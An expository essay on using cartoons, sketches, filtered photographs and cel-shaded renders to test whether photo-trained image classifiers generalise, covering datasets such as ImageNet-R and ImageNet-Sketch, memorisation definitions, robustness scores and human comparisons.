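# Cartoon and stylised images as tests of generalisation in vision models

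## The argument for testing photo-trained models on cartoons

Researchers sometimes test an image-recognition model by showing it cartoons, sketches or computer-drawn renders of objects it learned from photographs. People recognise a drawn cat at once. If the model does too, researchers count this as a sign that it has learned something about cats; if not, they suspect it has only learned how photographs of cats tend to look. The idea is more than a decade old and still current. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, illustrates the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data with a photograph of a king penguin and a cartoon of one.

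### From photographs to drawings

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The classifiers at issue here are neural networks, which compute the label through many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training consists of showing the network labelled images and adjusting the weights, a little at a time, so that the right label scores higher. The last step, the readout, turns the network's internal features into one raw score *y*ᵢ for each label *i*, and then into a share:

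*z*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ)

The shares add up to 1. The label with the largest share is the network's answer, and people quote that share as the network's confidence. With 1,000 labels, an even split would give each one 0.001. There is usually no label for "none of these", so the network gives an answer even for a picture of nothing in particular.

In most of this work, "trained on photographs" means trained on ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes how its builders scraped images from Flickr and general web searches, sorted them under nouns from the lexical database WordNet, and paid online workers to confirm that each image showed the named object. The usual version has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. ImageNet networks are convenient to test on cartoons because the annotators were told "photos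 only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", an instruction quoted in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020).

A stylised rendering is an image that shows a recognisable object without photographic surface detail. A photograph of a tabby cat includes fur, soft shadow, a blurred background and any effects of the camera. A pencil outline keeps the contour and the positions of the ears, eyes and tail, but drops nearly everything else. Cel shading, which renders a 3D model with a few flat bands of brightness and often dark outlines, keeps the pose and proportions but replaces gradual shading with hard steps. Flat, saturated colour keeps the regions of the animal in place but covers the fur, perhaps with a colour no real cat has. A style, which many papers call a domain, is the manner of depiction that a group of images shares. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*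 (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) and states the intuition behind this kind of test, that "a dog is a dog" in any of them.

A change of style that looks superficial to a person can change an image's pixels greatly. In *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015) collected photographs and artworks of 50 kinds of object, reduced each picture to four numbers that summarise its raw pixels, and compared the averages. In 67% of the comparisons, the average for an object was further from the average for the same object in the other medium than from the average for a different object in its own medium. By this crude measure, photographed horses tend to be closer to photographed elephants than to drawn horses.

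### Generalising, and two senses of memorising

A model generalises when it correctly labels images outside its training set. The usual measure is accuracy, the probability that the model's label *h*(*x*) equals the true label *y* for a random image *x* from some source *Q*. If *Q* is also the source of the training photographs, accuracy measures generalisation to new photographs. Test images that differ systematically from the training data, for example in style, are out-of-distribution (OOD).

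Photo-trained models lose more accuracy when the style of the images changes than when they are tested on new photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the original collection process to obtain 10,000 new photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 11 to 14% across a wide range of networks, and cite a later estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the new set was assembled. They also gathered paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, mislabelled 63.9% of these renditions, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes.

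In *Generalization in Neural Networks*, Rohlfs (2022) places new photographs and cartoons at different levels of generalisation. He treats a new photograph as a new sample, but a cartoon as part of a new domain, where the rule linking pixels to labels has changed so much that it is most practical to model it as a separate function. Li and colleagues start from the opposite intuition, that the dog and its label stay the same. If a cartoon poses a new task, a network that fails on it may still have learned its old task well. Cartoons therefore test how well a network has learned only if recognising a dog is the same task in every medium.

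Memorising has an exact definition in machine-learning theory, though it is not the one that the cartoon argument needs. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asks what happens to a training image when one leaves it out and trains again. For a training procedure *A*, a training set *S* and the *i*-th image *x*ᵢ with label *y*ᵢ:

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ after training on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ after training on *S* without image *i*]

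A value near 1 means that the network gets the image right only because it saw that image during training. Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5, and a recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), still gives this as the formal definition. Feldman also proves that when a dataset contains many rare sub-kinds of object, a learner has to memorise some labels to get close to the best achievable accuracy on new images. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes pockets of memorisation that coexist with broad generalisation, and warns that working definitions of memorisation vary widely.

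Cartoons test whether a network relies on surface features typical of its training images, so that recognition fails when those features are missing. This is memorising training appearance. It differs from storing the training images themselves, which would already cause failures on new photographs. Suppose a network calls anything with striped fur a tabby. Trained without any one of its tabby photographs, it would still label that photograph correctly, so Feldman's score is close to zero for every tabby in the training set. But an outline drawing lacks the striped fur the network needs to recognise a tabby.

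Cai and colleagues wrote that algorithms seem to "over-fit" the small region of possible images that photographs occupy. *Chimera* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about diagrams, calls this problem a "visual-memorization" shortcut and looks for it by comparing models' performance on real diagrams and on cleaned-up versions of the same content. A model that uses the content should do better on the clean versions, while one that relies on familiar-looking diagrams may do better on the messy originals. The effect was limited but measurable.

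Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a toy experiment that shows why fresh photographs may not be enough to test a photo-trained model. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it fell to guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules fit the original data, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons were smaller). New images with the same layout, however many, cannot show which rule a network has learned. That takes images in which the cues no longer occur together, such as a cartoon cat, which has a cat's form without the look of photographed fur.

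### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. The object is still recognisable in the rendering.
2. A model that has learned the object uses features that survive the rendering.
3. The style was absent from the model's training data.
4. The score reflects what the model has learned.

People conclude that a model has learned the object and can generalise across styles if it passes the test, and that it has memorised the appearance of its training images if it fails.

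Test images must be recognisable because a test needs a right answer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that white noise is very far out of distribution but useless as a test, because it contains nothing to recognise. Drawings can also become unrecognisable, so *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images with adjustable amounts of snow or cartoon style, had people sort pictures by whether they showed the class clearly, partly or not at all. People can recognise things in a very wide range of images. Boulton and Hall (2019), in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, note that we understand figurative art from outside our own culture and see castles in clouds.

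The substantial claim is that some features survive the change from photographs to art, and Cai and colleagues supply some early evidence for it. They trained several kinds of classifier on photographs, then tested them on both photographs and art. A method that counts small local patches (using a descriptor called SIFT) dropped from 84% correct on photographs to 44% on art. A classifier built on a neural network's features dropped from 97% to 73%. A model that explicitly represents how an object's parts lie relative to one another dropped only from 85% to 83%. So some features do seem to survive, and they have to do with spatial arrangement. The neural network still classified nearly three in four artworks correctly, with 50 classes to choose from. A "failure" on this kind of test is usually a drop in accuracy, and somebody has to decide how large a drop counts. It is also hard to certify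 that a network relies on form. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports networks that score high on the standard test of shape preference but still do poorly at finding abstract shapes in natural scenes.

It is plausible that ImageNet contains no cartoons, given the instruction to its annotators, but much less plausible that training data from the open web contains none. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Instagram, the source of about a billion training images for one of their networks, contains artistic renditions. If a model has trained on cartoons, its success on them is little evidence of how it would handle styles it hasn't seen.

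A model's score comes from its readout, which may lose information that the earlier layers have. *The Representation of Object Drawings and Sketches in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* starts from the puzzle that networks label drawings badly even though there is evidence that their internal representations of drawings and photographs are similar.

Even if all four premises are granted, they do not support the two conclusions equally well. If a model that has learned the object uses features that survive in a cartoon, then a model that fails has not learned the object in that sense. But inferring from a pass that a model has learned the object requires the converse, that nothing else could have produced the right label. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows by the grass around them, and such a network might well pass on a cartoon cow in a green field. The word "memorised"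 in the other conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow. Networks generalise a great deal, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, but often in ways nobody intended, such as confidently classifying an abstract pattern of curves and lines as a guitar.

### Piekniewski's cats

Filip Piekniewski, a researcher who was promoting a rival approach to machine vision, ran the test by hand in December 2016. He made five pictures from a photograph of a cat: a very simple "abstract cat", a rough sketch, a less rough sketch, the "best cat" he could draw, and the best cat with black and white swapped. He made new drawings because, he warned, anything already on the internet is either in a training set or soon will be. He added that the commercial service he tested might also train on his uploads, which could change later results.

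Piekniewski showed the drawings to VGG16 and ResNet-50, two networks trained on ImageNet, and to Clarifai, a commercial service. ImageNet has no general "cat" label, so he accepted tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese or Egyptian cat. VGG16 called the abstract cat a fire screen, though Piekniewski's two-year-old daughter was sure it was a cat. It labelled the best drawing an Egyptian cat, but with a confidence of 0.05, about the same as for zebra and triceratops. ResNet-50 got all five drawings wrong. It called the best one a dalmatian at 0.74, with Egyptian cat at 0.04, and called the inverted version a jaguar at 0.28. Clarifai did not recognise the abstract cat or the rough sketches. It returned "cat" as its seventh keyword for the best drawing, but not for the inverted version.

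He then did the reverse, cutting a cat photograph into pieces and rearranging them, which destroyed the animal's outline but kept its fur. ResNet-50 still classified the image as a tabby, with 91% confidence. He concluded that such networks rely only on texture, and that human vision generalises in completely different ways.

This example illustrates the argument well because it makes each premise visible. A toddler recognises the drawing, which keeps the animal's contour but not its fur. The drawings are new, and ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude drawings, though that instruction has no bearing on what Clarifai trained on. The network may have answered "dalmatian" because a line drawing, like a dalmatian, is mostly white with black marks, but this is a guess. The cut-up photograph also supports his reading, although a piece large enough to hold an ear or an eye preserves some local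 shape along with the fur.

This is a very weak measurement. It uses one kind of object, drawn by one person from one source photograph, and reports the response of only one human viewer. The fifth picture is the fourth inverted, so the five are not independent. The confidences are also hard to interpret, because a network that classifies a picture as some sort of cat may split its confidence among five cat labels. A fairly competent network could also miss all five pictures. ResNet-50 was right on 36.1% of the renditions that Hendrycks and colleagues later collected, and a network with that success rate would miss five unrelated drawings in a row about one time in nine.

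## How stylised test sets are made and scored

Piekniewski made all five of his test pictures from one photograph, so he could compare each drawing with a picture of the same cat. Drawing this way is impractical for hundreds of classes, so larger test sets come from existing artwork, filtered photographs, neural style transfer, 3D models under different shaders, or image generators. These methods differ in how much they change besides the style, which affects whether a model's mistakes can be attributed to style alone.

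### Collecting existing artwork

The most direct method is to search the web for pictures that artists have already made. These show the same classes as photographs but differ from them in nearly every other way at once. An illustrator may replace fur with flat orange, simplify the contour, enlarge the head and leave out the background. The advantage is that the pictures are real art, made for people to look at.

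Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R (R for renditions) from the kind of picture that ImageNet's "photos only" rule was supposed to keep out. It has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr. The search terms included "art", "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "video game". For a query such as "lighthouse cartoon", workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk picked out the images that showed a lighthouse in some rendition. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed pictures that fitted more than one class.

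The limit of 200 classes was partly practical. Strawberries are easier to find in art than radiators, and annotators would have struggled to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. A few ImageNet classes also already contain many renditions, despite the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of triceratops, which is extinct and so can't be photographed alive. This may be why VGG16's guesses for Piekniewski's best cat included triceratops, though one drawing isn't enough evidence to be sure.

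ImageNet-R covers more than cartoons. It also includes sculptures, toys and embroidery, and a photograph of a plush dog has the soft shadows and fuzzy surface found in ordinary photographs. The images are not labelled by style, so the usual score averages over all of them. A network could therefore do well on toys and badly on cartoons without the difference showing in the score.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected images in a single style, sketches, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and took 100 pictures per class. They then deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. The resulting set, ImageNet-Sketch, has 50 images per class, or 50,000 in total. Where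 fewer than 50 good sketches remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some classes have fewer than 50 distinct sketches. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled 12.0% of the set correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues later added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch to their own set, leaving out mirrored duplicates, entirely black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class. Because the two sets share images, they are not independent tests of a network.

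DomainNet is much larger and is meant for training as well as testing. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) built it for *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, which studies how a network that learns from labelled images in several styles can adapt to unlabelled images in another. They collected images of 345 classes in six styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches, "real" images (mainly photographs) and Quickdraw. For the first five, they searched for the class name together with the style, as in "aeroplane painting". Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours cleaning the results, keeping an image only if both annotators assigned to it agreed. They removed nearly two thirds of the 1.2 million images, leaving 423,500. This is a good reason to distrust any test set that takes its labels straight from a search engine.

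The Quickdraw images are doodles by players of an online game, which stores each doodle as a series of points. Peng and colleagues joined the points with smooth curves and took 500 doodles per class. Their paper gives DomainNet's total as 569,010 images, apparently with two digits swapped by mistake. The parts add up to about 596,000, and *Mutual Learning Network for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports 596,010.

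DomainNet can't directly test a network trained on ImageNet, because the network's 1,000 labels don't match DomainNet's 345 classes. In *ImageNet-D*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues proposed a version for such networks in the same six styles. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) maps the 164 DomainNet classes that overlap with ImageNet to 463 ImageNet labels. For a picture of a bird, any of ImageNet's 39 bird species counts as correct. Automatic name matching mapped hot dogs to dogs, so the researchers corrected the mapping by hand.

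Counting any matching ImageNet label as correct is sensible but makes the classes unequal. For "dog", 132 breed labels count as correct, while 102 of the classes have only one correct label. A network that picked among the 1,000 labels at random would be right about 13% of the time on dogs and 0.1% of the time on most other classes.

Some of ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-D are easy to understand. It often labelled clipart and paintings "comic book", infographics "website", and sketches "envelope". These labels are wrong for the object but describe the picture fairly well. ImageNet has no label for "a dog, in a comic book", so a wrong answer of this sort does not prove that the network failed to recognise the dog.

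CIFAR-10G is meant for smaller networks trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes. It appears to accompany *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* (Evans, Malhotra and Bowers, 2021), which gave networks fixed edge-detecting filters modelled on the primate visual system and reported accuracy gains of around 20 to 30% on new out-of-domain test images. Small test sets like this take little compute to run, but guessing alone scores 10% when there are 10 equally common classes.

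### Altering photographs

Removing detail from a labelled photograph takes less work. Raising the saturation changes only the colour. Posterising reduces each colour to a few levels. An edge filter draws dark lines where the brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel. The pose, proportions and background stay the same, and the image needs no new label.

An edge filter finds changes in brightness, which are not always the boundaries of objects. A person drawing a tabby chooses which lines to include, but a filter applied to a photograph of one also traces the stripes, the shadow and the pattern on the carpet. The result may look like a drawing but still contain much of the texture that a cartoon would leave out. Other filters remove too much and erase small objects.

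Salvador and Oberman (2022), in *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing*, converted ImageNet photographs into cartoons and drawings. They made the cartoons with a GAN, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real examples. They made the drawings with simple image processing that imitates coloured pencil. They then tested eight networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives the accuracies they reported, in per cent. The "relative" columns, calculated from those figures, give accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

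| Network | Photographs | Cartoon | Relative | Drawing | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 39.1 | 69 | 15.5 | 27 |
| VGG-19-BN | 74.2 | 49.6 | 67 | 20.9 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 54.0 | 71 | 23.7 | 31 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4 | 57.1 | 77 | 27.6 | 37 |
| ResNeXt-101-32x8d | 79.3 | 62.4 | 79 | 31.8 | 40 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.5 | 57.9 | 74 | 27.1 | 35 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 69.0 | 85 | 46.9 | 58 |
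| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3 | 69.0 | 83 | 44.6 | 54 |

Every network did far worse on the pencil drawings than on the cartoons, though both sets keep the photograph's layout and cartoons might seem the bigger change. The name of a style is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is. The two newest designs, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-S, kept the most accuracy. ResNet-50 kept 71% of its accuracy on these cartoons, but only 39% on ImageNet-R. The two sets use different classes, so the comparison is rough, but I would not treat machine-made cartoons as a substitute for ones drawn by people.

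Neural style transfer also starts from a photograph but takes the new look from a second picture, often a painting. The classic method runs both pictures through a trained network and records how strongly each internal feature *i* responds at each position *p*, written *F*ᵢₚ. It then searches for an image whose responses resemble the photograph's position by position, while the following sums resemble the painting's:

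*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢₚ *F*ⱼₚ

Each sum records how often two features occur together but not where, because it is taken over all positions. The sums therefore capture the painting's brushstrokes and colours without its layout. The output takes on this new texture and colour and roughly keeps the photograph's pose, proportions and background. If the texture comes from a photograph of another class, the output is a cue-conflict image, such as a cat with elephant skin.

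Strong stylisation bends contours and can erase eyes or wheels. A subtler problem is that the stylisation procedure usually uses an ImageNet classifier to represent the photograph's content, so the stylised image keeps only the content that the classifier's features preserve. This is awkward in a test of whether such classifiers have the right features.

### Rendering the same object twice

A 3D model stores the shape of an object, and a program called a shader works out how bright and what colour each visible point should be. Simple smooth shading sets brightness = max(0, **n**·**l**). Here **n** is the surface normal, an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out of the surface, and **l** is an arrow of length 1 pointing towards the light. The product **n**·**l** is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 where the surface faces the light and 0 where the light only grazes it, and the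 maximum turns surfaces that face away black. Cel shading rounds the result down to one of a few levels:

brightness = floor(*k* × max(0, **n**·**l**)) / *k*

If *k* = 3 and **n**·**l** = 0.74 at some point, then 3 × 0.74 = 2.22, which rounds down to 2, so the brightness is 2/3. A nearby point at 0.70 also gets 2/3, so the gradual shading between them disappears. A point at 0.66 gets 1/3, so the picture has a hard edge where the surface crosses from one band to the next.

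The experimenter can render the same cat once with each shader, keeping everything else the same, including the pose, background and camera position. Cel shading alone doesn't remove fur texture, because the shader multiplies the brightness by the 3D model's surface colours, which may come from a photograph of fur. Replacing those colours with flat orange is a separate step, and so is adding dark outlines. Making these changes one at a time, in three or four renders of one cat, can separate the effects of shading, texture and line.

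Rounding down also makes the object darker. For a sphere lit from the direction of the camera, the average brightness over the visible disc falls from 0.67 to 0.48 when *k* = 3. A network might then fail because the picture is dark. This is easy to fix by adding half a step to every band, which brings the average back to 0.65.

Two other problems are harder to solve. Realistic renders differ from photographs, so a network's accuracy on cel-shaded renders should be compared with its accuracy on realistic ones. If the network does badly on the realistic renders, the comparison shows little about the effect of cel shading. The cel-shaded models also keep lifelike proportions. A cel-shaded model of a real mouse lacks the huge round ears of a cartoon mouse, so success on renders may not carry over to drawn characters.

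### Prompting an image generator

An image generator can make any number of pictures from a written description such as "a cartoon of a lighthouse". Changing "photo" to "cartoon" in the description usually changes the viewpoint, the background and the lighthouse itself, as well as the style. Some generators can redraw an existing photograph in another style. This keeps the layout roughly constant, but the generator may still alter a detail such as an animal's ear or leave out a background object.

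When test images are generated, the prompt serves as the label, but the image may not match it, so *CNS-Bench* needed people to sort the images. Generators also tend to produce typical examples, and they are trained on large numbers of web pictures, possibly the same ones as the model under test. Researchers now use generated images to test models that answer questions about pictures, and the same problems arise there.

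### Why paired images make a cleaner comparison

A paired test set shows each object in a realistic and a stylised version, with the same pose and background. Filters, style transfer and 3D rendering produce such pairs almost automatically. Hand drawing can also produce pairs, and *The Representation of Object Drawings and Sketches in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* uses photographs, drawings and sketches of the same objects. An unpaired test set combines photographs with an unrelated collection of art, and the two have at most their object classes in common.

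With unpaired images, a drop in accuracy reflects both style and every other difference between the collections. For example, cartoon cats may face the viewer more often than photographed cats, which would help the network, but they may also be drawn on a blank page, which would hurt a network that uses sofas in the background to recognise cats.

ImageNet-D gives some idea of how large these other differences can be, because one of its styles is photographs. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports that ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9% of ordinary ImageNet images, 40.1% of ImageNet-D's "real" images and 76.0% of its clipart. The error rate is 52.1 points higher on clipart than on ImageNet, but 16.2 of those points, nearly a third, also appear on the "real" images, which are mostly photographs. Comparing clipart only with ImageNet would therefore attribute too much of the increase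 to style. The subtraction is crude, since the class lists differ and the effects may not simply add together, but a photographic baseline from the same collection is clearly better than none.

A fair comparison of error on photographs and renditions uses the same classes for both. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet photographs is 23.9% over all 1,000 classes, but 7.9% over the 200 in ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose partly so that mistakes would be glaring. Comparing its error on renditions with the 1,000-class figure would therefore understate the gap by 16 percentage points.

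Collected art still has an advantage over filtered photographs. Wang and colleagues stress that they gathered their sketches independently of ImageNet's validation photographs, whereas a filtered validation set inherits those photographs' peculiarities. Researchers also dispute whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to real ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if existing images have been altered. By these definitions, ImageNet-R is natural and ImageNet-Cartoon is synthetic. They tested 204 ImageNet networks and found that robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted performance on natural ones.

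I don't think this finding counts much against filtered cartoons, because the natural test sets in that study contained no art, only new photographs, video frames, objects in unusual settings and images selected for being difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues did use art, and found that several kinds of artificial distortion applied during training also helped on ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-D results fall between these two findings. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* ranked its networks on three tests and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The ImageNet-D ranking agreed with the ImageNet-R ranking at 0.73, and with the ranking on artificially corrupted photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones, at 0.54. Results on the corrupted photographs were therefore somewhat informative about performance on art, but less so than results on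 other art.

Pairs of original and stylised images are better evidence for claims about style alone, but claims about how a network will cope with the cartoons people actually draw require tests on those cartoons.

### Three ways to score the result

Write *a*₁ for a model's accuracy on the photographs and *a*₂ for its accuracy on the stylised images. The three common scores are:

raw drop = *a*₁ − *a*₂

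relative accuracy = *a*₂ / *a*₁

effective robustness = *a*₂ − β(*a*₁)

Here β(*a*₁) is the stylised accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with that accuracy on photographs.

The simplest measure is the raw drop in accuracy from photographs to stylised images, but it favours models that already do poorly on photographs. In the ImageNet-R comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, the network with the smallest gap had gone through adversarial training, which means learning from images with tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. Its error rose by 43.5 points, from 25.1% on photographs to 68.6% on renditions, compared with a rise of 56.0 points for the standard ResNet-50. The gap was small because the network already made many mistakes on photographs, and its error on renditions was the highest in the table.

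Relative accuracy partly corrects for this. On the pencil drawings in the table above, AlexNet had a smaller raw drop than ResNet-50, 41 points against 52, but ResNet-50 kept a larger share of its accuracy. Using relative accuracy doesn't always change the ranking, though. The adversarially trained network kept 42% of its accuracy on ImageNet-R and the standard one kept 39%, so the adversarially trained network still ranks higher even though it recognised fewer renditions.

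Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness because models that are more accurate on standard images tend to do better on nearly everything else too. To find β, they plotted accuracy on the shifted images against accuracy on the standard ones for 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training. They converted each accuracy *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and fitted a straight line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and one above it does better on the shifted images than its accuracy on the standard ones would predict.

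The scores can rank the same two models differently. In an invented example, ordinary models with 60% accuracy on photographs score 35% on a set of cartoons, and those with 90% score 68%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 60% | 90% |
| Cartoons | 40% | 65% |
| Raw drop | 20 points | 25 points |
| Relative accuracy | 67% | 72% |
| Expected on cartoons | 35% | 68% |
| Effective robustness | +5 points | −3 points |

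Model A has a smaller raw drop and higher effective robustness, while Model B has higher relative accuracy and recognises many more cartoons. B is the better choice for labelling cartoons. A's training method is more useful to someone looking for a way to improve how models handle style in particular, because B's accuracy on cartoons is slightly lower than expected from its accuracy on photographs.

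A poor model can therefore have high effective robustness. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images when a particular training method is added to a model. This measure is unrelated to relative accuracy. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. They were more accurate on these frames than their accuracy on unshifted images predicted, but less accurate than the same models without adversarial training.

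*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that, on the natural shifts it considers, changing only the amount of training data moves a model along the baseline. Its accuracy changes but its effective robustness doesn't, as long as the kind of data stays the same. If that holds for cartoons as well, a model can't raise its effective robustness just by training on more photographs of the same kind. But measuring effective robustness requires a reliable baseline, β, which a researcher with three models and a new set of cel-shaded renders doesn't have. Taori and colleagues also warn that on other shifts the baseline may follow a different trend or depend on the design of the network.

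The argument depends on the share of objects recognised in photographs that the model still recognises as cartoons, which none of these scores measures exactly. Relative accuracy can differ from this share because some of the correctly labelled cartoons may come from photographs that the model got wrong. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Cartoon, the published accuracies show only that the share is between 40% and 71%. The upper figure assumes that the model also got the original photograph right for every cartoon it got right. The lower figure assumes that it got the cartoon right for every photograph it got wrong, which is very unlikely. Results for each image would give the exact share, but only for a paired set.

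Per-image results can also show differences between models that average accuracy does not. Wang and colleagues retrained AlexNet to rely less on small patches, and its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose by only about one percentage point. Both versions got the same 5,025 sketches right, but the original alone got another 1,098 and the retrained version alone got another 1,617. One of the sketches that only the retrained version recognised was a stethoscope, which the original labelled a hook.

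## Whether people recognise the objects, and what that comparison proves

The argument relies on human viewers to show that the objects are still recognisable, and often also to show that people can generalise to styles they have never seen. Boulton and Hall call this generalisation a fact but cite no experiment for it. It is easy to show that people recognise drawings, but much harder to find out whether they would do so without practice, since nearly everyone has had some.

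### Adults on photographs and drawings

In the 1980s the psychologists Biederman and Ju timed people as they named objects from full-colour photographs and from line drawings. According to lecture slides from Princeton University, people named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster but with an error rate 3.9% higher, so colour, texture and shading helped very little, if at all. In the brain recordings reported in *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, information about an object's category emerged about as fast for drawings as for colour photographs. However, *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* found that line width, exposure and contrast all changed how quickly people named a drawing.

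In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) showed people and a network the same photographs, drawings and sketches of 42 objects, half of them natural and half man-made. A professional artist made the drawings and sketches. The drawings keep the contours of the photographs almost exactly but heavily alter the colour and texture. The sketches have less detail, distorted contours and some features of the wrong size. The photographs had no background, so the network couldn't use grass to identify a cow.

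On Mechanical Turk, 480 people typed one-word names for the pictures. Each person saw only one kind of picture, so nobody could recognise a sketch from having already seen the photograph. Singer and colleagues also tested three versions of VGG-16, a 2014 network that Piekniewski tested on his cat images too. One version had ordinary ImageNet training, one was trained on ImageNet photographs with their textures replaced by style transfer, and one had its later layers retrained on drawings. The table gives the percentage of pictures that people and each version of the network named correctly.

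| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 96 | 90 |
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 79 | 14 | 2 |
| VGG-16, stylised training | 79 | 50 | 14 |
| VGG-16, retrained on drawings | 86 | 79 | 21 |

Of 42 pictures of each kind, the ordinary network correctly identified 33 photographs, six drawings and one sketch. Without the human scores, its poor result on sketches could have been put down to the sketches being unrecognisable. If anything, the scoring favoured the network, because any of ImageNet's dog breeds counted as "dog", while people had to type the category name or a synonym.

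Singer and colleagues also looked for where in the network the processing of drawings went wrong. For every pair of the 42 objects, they measured how differently a given layer responded to the two, once with photographs and once with drawings. They then correlated the two lists of 861 differences. A high correlation means that pairs that differ more in photographs also tend to differ more in drawings. The correlation rose up to the fourth of the network's five pooling layers, which shrink the image by summarising neighbouring positions, and fell sharply after that. It did not fall in an untrained network with random weights, which suggests that training on photographs caused the drop.

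A simple classifier could still learn from the late layers to separate drawings of natural objects from drawings of man-made ones. But a classifier trained on photographs did no better than chance on drawings. For the last row of the table, Singer and colleagues froze everything up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained the rest on about 51,000 pictures from ImageNet-Sketch. The retrained network scored as well on drawings as the original had on photographs. Its score on sketches remained far below the human score, so the later layers can't fully explain the network's difficulty with sketches.

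VGG-16 is weak by current standards. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, tested much newer networks on 24 items, such as a giraffe, a cherry and a key. Each item came as a photograph, a line drawing and a geometric cartoon made of at most ten lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles. For each photograph, they ranked the 24 cartoons by how close a network's internal features for each cartoon were to its features for the photograph, and recorded the rank of the matching cartoon. The networks didn't have to produce a label. Pajot and colleagues did the same for the other pairings of styles. Random ordering would give an average rank of 12.5. The best network, a version of Dinov3, which learns from unlabelled images, averaged 2.2.

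Pajot and colleagues conclude that the networks still fall short of people, to whom they assign a rank of 1. They inferred that rank without measuring it. They used only cartoons that ten adults had named with over 90% accuracy, and reasoned that people who can name every cartoon can also match it to its photograph. This is probably true, but choosing the images this way fixes the human score in advance.

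### Young children

Adults have had decades to look at pictures, so one way to test the role of practice is to see how early the ability to recognise objects in them appears. *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* reports that three-year-olds can identify objects from sparse images shown for 100 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after. An earlier account of this work, *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024), reports that the objects had complete, perturbed or deleted contours. Temple University (2025) adds that the preschoolers outperformed the best vision models then available, except those with more visual experience than a human could ever have. However, *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings* starts from the expectation that children keep getting better at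 recognising line drawings well into their school years.

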